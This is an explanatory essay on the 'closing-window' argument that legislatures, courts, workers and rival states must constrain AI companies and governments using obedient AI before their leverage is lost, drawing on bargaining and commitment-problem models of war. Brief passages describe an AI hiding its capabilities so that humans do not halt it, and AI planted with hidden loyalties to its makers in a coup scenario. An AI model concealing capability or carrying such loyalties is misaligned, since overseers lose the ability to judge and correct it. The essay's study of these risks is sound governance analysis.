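# The Closing-Window Argument for Constraining AI-Empowered Actors Early

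## The argument and its premises

According to the closing-window argument, anyone who wants to limit the people and organisations that command powerful AI systems has to do so early. Its premises are that a body such as a legislature, court or rival state can bind such an actor only while it still has some hold over the actor, and that advances in AI weaken that hold. Versions of the argument appeared in research on AI governance in 2025 and 2026, and legislators have begun to use similar language. It differs from the better-known worry that AI systems will escape human control, because it concerns who can restrain the users of AI systems that do as they are asked.

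### A company and a legislature

The United States Congress, for example, can do a good deal to constrain a company that trains frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their day), such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though many of the measures exist only in draft. After the 2026 midterm elections, Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the AI investigations that lawmakers plan in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The outgoing Congress declined to restrict AI, but the incoming majority is preparing many bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

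The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, illustrates how strictly Congress could regulate AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to open their unredacted records to a licensed outside verifier at any time. Breaches would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing, deploying or even internally using a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Defying it would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators had drafted their own version of a power to block unsafe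 models. These are proposals, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

The company's executives and investors can spend money to influence who is elected to Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) with ties to the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. OpenAI's president is among the biggest donors to one network of these committees, which wants light regulation, while Anthropic backs a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate,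 Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety, and most of the Republicans whom the networks backed in November also lost. So far, the spending looks like a weak way to influence Congress. The company's knowledge is probably a greater advantage, since it learns what its models can do before any legislator does.

Congress is therefore in the stronger position, provided it uses its power. "The window to get AI policy right is closing," Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in the announcement from Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Peters shares the familiar concern that law lags behind technology. A legislature can catch up later, though the delay does some harm. The closing-window argument is about a worse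 outcome, in which Congress might one day know exactly what to do and pass the law, but no longer be able to make the company obey.

### Principals, overseers and obedient AI

A *principal* is the person, company or government whose instructions an AI system follows. An *overseer* is anyone meant to check a principal, such as a legislature, court, regulator, board, electorate, workforce or rival state. In the example, the company is the principal and Congress is the overseer. The *capability gap* is the difference between what the principal can do with its AI and what its overseers can do with theirs.

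*Leverage* is what an overseer can withhold from a principal or inflict on it if the two do not agree. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, includes both kinds in a game-theoretic model. One is dependence, where the stronger party needs something the weaker one supplies. The other is the loss the weaker party can inflict, which Mohseni measures against what the stronger party can produce, so a penalty of fixed size loses force as its target grows. For example, the FRONTIER Act's top fine for one continuing violation is $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. That is nearly three quarters of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but less than one percent for a company that takes in $500 billion. A prison sentence for the chief executive does not lose force in this way, but it still requires someone able to make the arrest.

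*Obedient AI* is AI that reliably does what its principal wants, whatever that is. Much research on AI safety aims at something close to this, but success would solve only part of the problem of controlling AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control (whether anyone can monitor or stop an AI system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be stopped). Perfect obedience gives the principal full technical control without giving overseers any control.

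Obedient AI may weaken an existing check on powerful people, which is their need for other people's cooperation. A chief executive who wants to hide a dangerous test result today needs engineers to go along, and any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. An obedient AI would do the engineers' work without those risks. The same is true of governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power through a society. Successful alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) would not remove the danger they describe, because the makers may intend the AI to serve one person. Society can't count on later, more capable AI to undo a seizure of power either, because the people who had seized power would control that AI too, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the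 Intelligence Explosion*.

Complete obedience is a simplification, since developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. But an AI that refuses its principal's orders is itself a constraint on the principal, and someone has to insist on that constraint while they can still get it adopted.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

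1. AI adds to a principal's power faster than it adds to the power of that principal's overseers.
2. Past some capability gap, the overseers can no longer enforce a constraint on the principal.
3. The overseers cannot regain that ability at any price they could pay.
4. A constraint that the overseers impose before that point still holds after it.

Therefore, overseers who want to constrain the principal must do so early.

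Step 1 is a claim about rates, so although AI may well make Congress better at its job, the step is still true if the company gains faster. But a widening gap is harmless on its own. Large firms have long had more engineers than their regulators without becoming ungovernable, so step 2 has to add a threshold beyond which enforcement fails. Enforcement here means detecting a breach, deciding on a response and imposing a penalty that hurts, and losing the ability to do any one of these may be enough to make it fail. Step 3 rules out the reply that overseers could lose the ability to enforce for a while and then recover it. The *point of no return* is the moment when steps 2 and 3 have both come true.

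Writers usually leave step 4 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose that Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027 and that steps 1 to 3 are all correct. On the day the company crosses the threshold, Congress can no longer enforce rules against it, including the 2027 act. The act has produced some years of compliance, which may be worth having, but it has not bound the company for the period the argument is about. The argument needs a *binding constraint*, a rule the principal obeys even when it would rather not, because it cannot break the rule or would lose too much by doing so. That constraint must also stay binding after the overseers' leverage has gone. The premises are in some tension, because the more completely overseers lose the power to enforce rules, the harder it is to see what keeps the old rule in force.

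The word "must" in the conclusion is also conditional, because the four steps address only when a given constraint is possible, not whether it is a good idea.

This four-step form is a reconstruction, and those who have made versions of the argument rely on different parts of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today, they say, that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. Once it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will work to keep their advantage, and by then it will be too late. On this account, the window closes as people learn who stands to gain, which could happen before any large capability gap opens.

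Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the argument to coups by company heads, heads of state and military officials, and want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. They address step 4 more openly than most, conceding that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. But they note that removing some of them would take more than one party's consent, and that other powerful actors might defend the rest.

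In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to. The paper describes how they could lose that ability, such as through the spread of untracked chips or the release of dangerous models, and recommends acting now to preserve it. Much of the paper's concern is with AI that nobody can contain, so only some of it applies to a principal whose AI is obedient.

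Mohseni's model is mainly about humans and AI systems. Humans stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. Mohseni also argues that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so devices that hold it to those terms are most likely to work if humans build them while they still have leverage.

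### Strong and weak versions

The argument has two versions with different conclusions. In the strong version, *only* constraints imposed before the point of no return can bind the principal. In the weak version, early constraints are easier to impose and more likely to bind than late ones. This requires only a steady decline in leverage, not a threshold. The two versions justify quite different policies. If the strong version is true, a legislature that badly needs a constraint should prefer a clumsy rule now to a well-made one that comes too late. If only the weak version is true, the legislature can weigh the leverage it would lose by waiting against whatever it would learn.

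The strong version would be refuted if, in even one clear case, overseers imposed a new constraint on a principal that had already passed the gap at which enforcement supposedly fails, and succeeded in enforcing it. Evidence that lost enforcement capacity comes back would also refute it, for instance if regulators regularly caught up after getting the same AI a year or two later. The strong version also fails if early constraints collapse too, because then no constraint binds at all.

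Barnett argues that governments should move early because nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and governments may recognise one only after passing it. That is reasonable if such points exist, but a threshold that nobody can locate is hard to test. Some of the burden of proof therefore falls on the argument's defenders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly notes that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

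The weak version is easier to test because it makes a comparison. It would be false if rules that overseers imposed late had generally held as well as early ones and been no more burdensome. It would also be weakened if public demand for rules rose faster than leverage fell, and there is a little evidence of that from the United States in 2026. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign-finance observers read as a sign that the industry knew how unpopular it had become. The outgoing Congress declined to restrict AI, but the majority in the incoming one wants to. For this pair of overseer and actor, the prospects for a constraint seem to have improved over this one year while the models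 got better. The evidence is thin because it concerns the will to make rules more than the power to enforce them, and the bills may still fail, but a defender of the weak version has to take it into account.

### How the argument changes with the pair

Step 2 is hard to believe when the principal is a company and the overseer is a state, as has been the case so far. The state has police, courts and an army, and the company's staff and buildings are on its territory. Enforcement would fail only if the company acquired something like military force or the state could no longer use its own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe one way this could happen, in which a chief executive orders obedient AI to plant hidden loyalties in its successors, and some of those successors end up running military systems. Otherwise, the company has to rely on political influence, and Barnett classes the influence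 of AI companies as reversible.

Courts facing a head of government start from a weaker position. They have no troops and depend on officials to carry out judgments that the head of government dislikes. If AI systems that answer to the head of government replace those officials, the courts lose their leverage even if the judges have equally good AI, so the capability gap, and therefore step 1, hardly matters here. The window closes as the government automates its staff, at a pace set by procurement and politics. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a popular president deploys loyal AI throughout the executive branch with minimal checks for legality, and the judiciary, under pressure, permits it, giving up its own leverage.

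Until the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is decided, a leading state and other states could each become either the principal or the overseer. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. This holds for any government that values the first fifth more than the last, but not for one that values domination for its own sake. In this case the argument depends almost entirely on step 4, because once the race is over the winner no longer has a reason to share, and no court or other common authority can hold it to its word.

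Workers can also be overseers, though less obviously. Nearly all their leverage over owners comes from the owners' dependence on their work, which they can stop doing. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI-enabled platforms that reorganise pay, hiring and monitoring faster than workers can organise a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse see an opening for AI researchers, who could refuse as a bloc to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines, but expect most of that influence to vanish once AI automates their research. The researchers would have to act together. In Mohseni's model, a group of suppliers whom the buyer can replace with identical ones gets no more than it would without a deal, however badly the buyer needs what they supply, so a lone researcher may have little leverage even today. The window for workers to constrain owners closes when machines can do the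 workers' jobs, which is an unusually definite closing date, and it may never open if the workers don't organise. Workers can't make law as a legislature can, so to keep any gains after that date they must use their leverage to secure a contract or a statute while they still have it, and then rely on someone else to enforce it.

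## Why terms agreed early differ from terms agreed late

Workers who can still strike will get better terms than workers whom machines have already replaced. It is less obvious why the two sides can't agree now on terms that suit both, and then keep to them. One explanation, from political scientists who study war, is that power shifts between signing an agreement and carrying it out, and the side that has grown stronger reopens the terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals stop accepting limits once they know who will win, even if nobody's power has changed.

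### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Each side's *disagreement point* is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. Suppose Congress and an AI company disagree about how the company may use its models, and full control over the matter is worth 1. If Congress forced a showdown, by passing a strict law and pursuing the company through the courts, it would have a 90 percent chance of winning, and the fight would reduce its payoff by 0.1. Its disagreement point is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and it will reject any deal worth less than 0.8 to it. If its chance of winning were 10 percent, its disagreement point would be zero, and it would have to take whatever the company offered.

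In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, since war is costly and there is always some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer. One reason is that states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. But Fearon showed that war can break out even when both sides have complete information, if one of them is growing stronger.

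In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand in every period, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. A war settles the issue permanently in the winner's favor. The rising state's chance of winning is low in the first period and higher from the second period onward. Once its chance has risen, it will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the rival with only its disagreement point. The rising state may want to promise gentler terms in the first period, but it will have no reason to keep that promise later, and no third party can enforce it. The best the rival can get from a deal is therefore everything at stake in the first period and bad terms after that. If the rival expects more than that from an immediate war, it attacks.

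The rival attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the rival's cost of fighting, and δ is the discount factor, meaning the worth today of one unit that arrives next period. The inability of a party that is growing stronger to promise credibly that it will keep today's terms is called a *commitment problem*.

Neither state is mistaken or malicious. They agree about who would win a war and understand each other's motives perfectly. Even if the declining state expects no attack, it fears, as Fearon puts it, the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried that growing Russian power would let Russia push harder in the Balkans, whether or not it ever invaded anyone. A Russian promise to hold back might have suited both sides, but it was so plainly unenforceable that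 it wasn't worth proposing. Congress can have the same worry about a company without suspecting its executives of planning a coup, because the company probably won't bargain once it no longer has to.

The model also allows some ways to make an early deal hold. A third party could enforce it. The rising side could give up some of the sources of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. An AI company might do something similar by placing part of its computing capacity under someone else's control. Or the declining side could bind itself to fight later even at poor odds, which would keep its bargaining position from falling. It is hard to believe that a legislature could do this, because it would have to commit its successors to a fight they expected to lose.

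### A two-period example

Let control be worth 1 in each of two periods, and let the discount factor be 0.9, so that control throughout is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A showdown costs the overseer 0.1, and its winner keeps control for both periods. An overseer with a 90 percent chance of winning now can expect

0.9 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.61

from confronting the principal.

Suppose the overseer's chance of winning a showdown will fall to 10 percent next period. A showdown then would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the principal could safely leave the overseer with nothing. Even if the principal concedes all control in the first period, the overseer gets only 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.0, so it does better to confront now. If its chance will fall only to 80 percent, a showdown next period would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the principal has to offer at least that. The deal can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 =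 1.63 to the overseer, slightly more than confronting now. The two options are worth the same when next period's chance is about 78 percent.

The confrontation is wasteful because both sides would prefer a deal in which the overseer kept 85 percent of control in both periods. That deal would be worth 1.615 to the overseer and 0.285 to the principal, which can expect at most 0.19 from a confrontation now. But in the second period, the deal would leave the principal with 0.15 when it had a 90 percent chance of winning everything, so the principal would reopen the terms, as the overseer can foresee.

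The speed of the overseer's decline matters as well as its size. With a third period added, control throughout is worth 2.71 and confronting now is worth 2.34. If the overseer's chance of winning drops from 90 to 70 percent next period and stays there, the best it can expect without confronting is 2.11, so it should confront. If its chance drops first to 85 percent and then to 70, the deal can be worth 2.36, so it should not confront. The overseer ends up equally weak in both cases, but in the slower decline confronting is never worthwhile, so it loses its leverage without ever confronting.

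In the example, the overseer can sometimes do better by waiting than by acting at once. If its chance of success will hold at 90 percent for one more period and then fall to 10, waiting one period before confronting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 1.61 = 2.45. This is better than confronting now if the principal concedes at least 0.89 of control in the meantime. The rule is to act before the drop, which helps only an overseer that knows when the drop is coming. The overseer also needs to allow for delays, since new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would speed this up by much.

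The example follows Fearon in giving the principal all the bargaining power, so the overseer never gets more than its disagreement point in the second period. This assumption doesn't matter much. If the principal would also lose 0.1 in a showdown, and the overseer got the best terms the principal would accept, then an overseer with a 10 percent chance of winning next period would get 0.2 in that period instead of nothing. The whole deal would be worth 1.18, still far below 1.61.

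The other assumption is that the winner of a showdown keeps control for both periods, and the result depends on it. If a victory lasted only one period, confronting now would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 this period and nothing the next, and the overseer should take the concession instead. The assumption is step 4 of the closing-window argument, that an early constraint still holds later, so anyone who uses the commitment problem to argue for early rules has already assumed that the rules last.

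### How large a shift has to be

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised Fearon's result beyond war. The same difficulty arises when four conditions hold: the parties cannot commit to future divisions of what they share; each can use some form of power to lock in a share; using that power destroys part of the total; and the amounts they could lock in change over time. Powell's examples include coups, civil wars and politicians using inefficient bureaucratic arrangements to insulate a policy from their opponents. One reason he gives for why parties may be unable to commit is that one Congress cannot bind another.

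Powell's condition for a breakdown comes from asking how much the rising side could possibly promise. It can hand over everything in the current period. For the future, it can credibly promise only what is left after it has taken what it could secure by force, because it would never settle for less than that. If the total still falls short of what the declining side could lock in today, bargaining fails. Rearranged, the condition is

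δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides could lock in, and B is the value of everything there is to share. On the left is the size of the shift in power over one period. On the right is the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two sides would save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than the surplus.

When power shifts once in the model and the parties are very patient, this simplifies to a rule of thumb. If fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the declining side fights when the other side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). It would fight to prevent a rise of more than about 11 percentage points if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, or more than 50 points if fighting destroys a third.

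That result counts against the closing-window argument as much as it supports it. If a showdown with a leading AI company would do great harm, for example because the economy depends on the company's models, overseers can rationally let much of their leverage disappear. The theory explains why late terms are worse for overseers, but it doesn't show that acting early is worth the harm it might cause.

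Sometimes the parties are bargaining over a source of power. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory, and each piece strengthens the state that gains it. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the states never fight, even as one gradually loses territory to the other. The stronger state keeps making demands that leave the other just indifferent between fighting and giving way. War comes when a concession causes a sudden shift in power, as when a mountain pass changes hands, and Powell finds that the shift usually has to be fairly large.

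Simon Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sees the same structure in a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves, because any compromise that allows a little improvement also allows a little shift in power. Goldstein is concerned with AI that has its own goals, but the same point applies to letting a company train its next model or a government automate one more department. Each step can look too small to fight over. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in capability would be among the most dangerous kinds of shift, and they may be as a cause of war. For the oversight of principals, gradual gains seem at least as worrying, because the overseer never has a reason to stop them.

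History is a limited guide to how often shifts in power are large enough to matter. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts of power between states as exceedingly rare. If AI produces only ordinary economic growth, commitment problems of this sort should therefore be rare too. The cases Goldstein collects from the literature mostly involve weapons and logistics: Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, and the Iraqi nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb a reactor in 1981.

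There is also reason to think the commitment problem is mild inside a well-ordered state, because companies and legislatures have courts to enforce their bargains and Fearon's states do not. If an AI company signs a binding settlement with a regulator this year and grows ten times richer by next year, a judge can still enforce the settlement. The commitment problem returns when the company, or a head of government, expects to become too powerful for the courts to constrain. Shifting power is therefore enough to support the closing-window argument between states, but between a company and a state it adds little support unless enforcement also fails.

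### Halting before the terms get worse

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to AI development and replaces the showdown with a less violent option. The model has two periods. After the first, the weaker side can keep the first-period agreement in force by halting the transition to more capable and more independent AI. If it lets the transition continue, the two sides strike a new bargain based on their strength at that point. When the AI is obedient, the overseers are the weaker side and the principal is the stronger side.

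The first part of the paper's Proposition 5 is that the weaker side halts progress whenever the later agreement would give it less than it has now. If it would halt at a given level of the stronger side's independence and bargaining power, it would also halt at any higher level. Halting can leave both sides worse off than they would be under some division of the later, larger gains. The second part is that if the stronger side could credibly commit in the first period to the share it will leave in the second, the weaker side would halt only when nothing better for both was available.

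Principals therefore have their own reason to want early constraints. A company that could bind itself to acceptable terms would have less to fear from a legislature that might otherwise stop it from training models at all. Companies make public pledges, but these don't help with the commitment problem if a company can withdraw them next year.

The terms of the promise also depend on when it is made. Mohseni points out that the two sides have to bargain over the terms of any commitment device, using the power they have at the time. An overseer has something valuable to offer in exchange for guarantees while it can still call a halt, but nothing to offer later. The device must also restrain a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and Mohseni gives no example of a device that would do this.

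Mohseni shows that the weaker side will let progress continue without any commitment if the stronger side cares enough about the weaker side's welfare, but moderate care can make things worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, wasteful halts occur in most of the possible later situations if the stronger side does not care at all, in even more of them if it cares moderately, and in none once its care passes a threshold close to the maximum. Moderate care makes things worse because it leads the stronger side to offer better terms in the first period, which gives the weaker side more to lose by going on. If this carries over to companies, a fairly public-spirited AI developer could face more pressure to stop than an indifferent one.

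Real halting powers are weaker than the model's. The FRONTIER Act's stop order, for instance, would be temporary and reserved for emergencies, so it could not freeze the balance of power between Congress and a company. Overseers must also know when to halt. Mohseni proves that if humans would halt any highly capable AI, such an AI does best to hide its capability, provided that the downside of hiding is small relative to the chance that hiding works and what the AI gains by continuing. An executive who expects regulators to halt the strongest models has much the same incentive. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

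### The same logic recommends preventive war

Fearon and Powell were explaining wars, and military planners can use their reasoning as easily as legislators can. If a rival state has a good chance of destroying another country's AI programme today but a poor chance in a few years, it is in the overseer's position, and by the logic of the two-period example it should attack. This should worry anyone who uses the argument to justify early regulation.

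OscarD (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, accepts the conclusion with some alarm. The essay estimates that a country which alone develops superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no other country could constrain it. Such a country could break every treaty it had signed, so its rivals may have a self-interested case for striking first. OscarD adds that rivals would much prefer a foreign superintelligence to risking a nuclear war if the leading country could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share its wealth.

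Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a survey of the options for avoiding one, places the proponents of mutual sabotage threats at the high end and a group that includes the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette at the low end. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treat the danger as dependent on a set of variables rather than as an automatic result of a race.

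Several doubts concern the shift in power itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that Fearon does not expect AI to neutralise nuclear deterrents, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt. Other analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If either view is right, a state that falls behind in AI keeps most of its disagreement point and has little reason to attack. But in a crisis, leaders act on what they believe, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make them quick to attack.

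The losses from war are another reason for doubt. In the two-period example, with the overseer's chance about to collapse from 90 to 10 percent, confrontation stops being worthwhile once the losses from it exceed 0.71. A longer future raises that limit, because there is more to lose, but a nuclear war could destroy more than either side hopes to keep. President Eisenhower considered a version of this choice in a 1953 letter, quoted by Powell, in which he wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige the United States "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force, so the American position was about to get much worse. Eisenhower did not attack. One case proves little, but it shows that a government can understand this argument and still decline to act on it.

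Those who want to prevent such a war mostly try to change a rival's calculations about whether to start one. Patell and Guest examine a strategy in which the United States shows in advance that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One difficulty is that penalties that look large today, such as damage to a country's reputation, may look trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly strong. Another is that intentions change, both because new people take office and because power may alter the people who hold it, so a rival can learn little from even a sincere promise about the government that will have to keep it. Patell and Guest think credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get such power. Real rivals are less certain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or expect it to be temporary,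 in which case a modest increase in their confidence in American restraint could be enough to keep them from war.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of attack. In terms of the example, resilience keeps a falling state's chances at 80 percent instead of letting them fall to 10. Similarly, an overseer within a country would have less need for a showdown or an early rule if it could slow the decline of its own leverage.

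### The veil of ignorance

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more hopeful argument, that there is a period in which even the strongest parties would volunteer for limits. They call it a veil of ignorance, a term that usually refers to a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. In the race to superintelligence, nobody actually knows who will win, so each contender has to consider the limits from the loser's point of view as well as the winner's.

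Suppose five contenders have equal chances of winning a race for all the world's power and resources, and each values a share at its square root. This is a simple way to model the first part of a share being worth more than the last. A sure 20 percent is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.447 to each contender, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. All five therefore prefer an equal division, which is worth more than twice as much to them as the race.

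Now let one of them become more confident. A contender who puts its own odds of winning at p values the race at p, so it refuses the equal division once p exceeds 0.447, or about 45 percent. It may still accept a different deal. The smallest sure share that it would take instead of racing is p², which gives:

| Contender's own odds of winning | Smallest sure share it would accept |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
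| 45% | 20% |
| 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% |

The veil therefore thins gradually. A contender with a 90 percent chance of winning would still give up as much as 19 percent of the world to avoid the risk of losing, and one with a 99 percent chance would give up about 2 percent. As with shifting power, the terms depend on each side's prospects, but here they change as soon as those prospects become known, even if the leader can't yet coerce anyone.

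Whether contenders accept an agreement depends heavily on its form. In the agreement between the United States and China that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the winner shares with the loser. Suppose the winner keeps 80 percent and the loser gets 20. With the same square-root values, a contender with a chance p of winning expects 0.894p + 0.447(1 − p) from the agreement and p from racing without one, so it prefers the agreement as long as p is below about 81 percent. A contender can therefore be much more confident of winning and still accept insurance for the loser than it could with a fixed share of one fifth, because it still gets most of the prize if it wins. If rivals are already optimistic, insurance for the loser is the better proposal.

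### When rivals refuse

Overconfidence can prevent a deal that everyone should want. If three of the five contenders each believe they have a 50 percent chance of winning, all three will refuse an equal division, even though their odds add up to 150 percent and at least one must be wrong. There are already signs of such confidence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting in September 2026 that the United States is leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". This may be rhetoric, but a president who believed it would be near the bottom of the table. Overestimating one's chances is also a common cause of war, and Goldstein expects more overestimation than usual with AI because its capabilities are so hard to measure.

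Appetite for risk has a similar effect. A contender that values twice the share exactly twice as much is indifferent between a sure 20 percent and a one-in-five chance of everything. It refuses an equal division if it thinks its odds are even slightly better than the others'. If it values a share at the square of its size, because it wants to dominate, a sure 20 percent is worth 0.04 to it and the gamble is worth 0.2. It would then take the equal division only if it put its own odds below 4 percent. People who found companies to build superintelligence, or who fight their way to the top of a government, have probably taken more risks than most, so the square-root assumption may make them look more cautious than they are.

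The veil also fails when everybody can see who is ahead, and some measures that help with shifting power would make this happen sooner. OscarD suggests that more common knowledge about frontier AI would reduce the risk of war on balance, because states that agree about their relative strength can bargain more easily. However, a country that learned more about a rival's progress might become more worried. Published measurements of AI capability would also show the leader that it is ahead, so rivals that need both an agreement on sharing and a system for inspecting each other's work would do well to sign the agreement first.

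Most people, including ordinary voters and typical legislators, have practically no chance of ending up in sole control of superintelligent AI, so they will always favour limits on whoever wins. But as the winner becomes clear, the few company heads and national leaders who are contenders lose their willingness to accept limits, and everyone else then has to impose them by law or some other leverage. That leverage could also disappear first. If Congress lost its hold over all the leading AI companies while it was still unclear which of them would win, the companies would still have a reason to limit one another.

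## Whether AI strengthens principals faster than their overseers

The commitment problem arises only if power is shifting towards the principal, as step 1 of the closing-window argument claims. That claim depends on whether the principal's power is growing faster than its overseers' power. Most published figures on AI progress cover only the principal's side, so they can't settle the question on their own.

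### Two growth rates

Suppose an overseer starts out nine times as strong as a principal, and the principal's strength doubles every six months. (Treating strength as a single number is a big simplification, since a court order and a data centre have no common unit.) What happens next depends on how fast the overseer grows:

| Overseer's strength doubles every | Overseer's lead after two years | Time until the two are equal |
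|---|---|---|
| two years | 1.1 to 1 | about 2.1 years |
| nine months | 3.6 to 1 | about 4.8 years |
| six months | 9 to 1 | never |

If R is the overseer's initial lead, and d₁ and d₂ are the doubling times of the principal and the overseer in years, the two become equal after

log₂R ÷ (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

years. For the first row this is 3.17 ÷ (2 − 0.5), or about 2.1. Parity is only a convenient marker, because overseers might lose the ability to enforce rules well before it or well after it.

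A bigger head start helps the overseer less than one might expect. If its initial lead were ten times larger, so that it began 90 times as strong, parity in the first row would come after 4.3 years. Shortening its doubling time from two years to nine months instead would delay parity slightly longer.

Some overseers grow as fast as the principal but get the same AI later. Their lead holds as long as progress is steady, however fast, but shrinks if progress accelerates. If the delay is half a year and strength doubles every six months, the overseer is always one doubling behind where it would be without the delay, so its lead is 4.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same delay puts it two doublings behind and the lead shrinks to 2.25 to 1. At a month and a half, it is four doublings behind and the principal is ahead.

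### From capability to leverage

A principal can also become more capable than its overseers while they keep leverage over it. Suppose, in Mohseni's model, that the stronger side cares nothing for everyone else and that they cannot inflict any loss on it. Whether a bargain could still leave both sides better off than they would be without each other then depends on the stronger side's independence, which is the fraction of its output it could maintain without the others, and not on its capability. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If a quarter is also enough to sustain their labour and infrastructure, such a bargain exists until the stronger side can produce three quarters of its output without them.

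To conclude that leverage falls as capability grows, Mohseni must assume that independence rises with capability and that the losses people can inflict shrink relative to what the stronger side produces. Mohseni acknowledges that these assumptions are not results of the model, and that dependence on human work might never end if new tasks for people keep appearing. The case for step 1 therefore depends on evidence about particular ways better AI gives a principal more power over an overseer.

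### AI that speeds up AI research

A company whose models help build their successors could improve faster than regulators and rivals who get only the finished product. This makes every other use of AI more effective and produces the acceleration that hurts late adopters, though by itself it gives the company no power over anyone.

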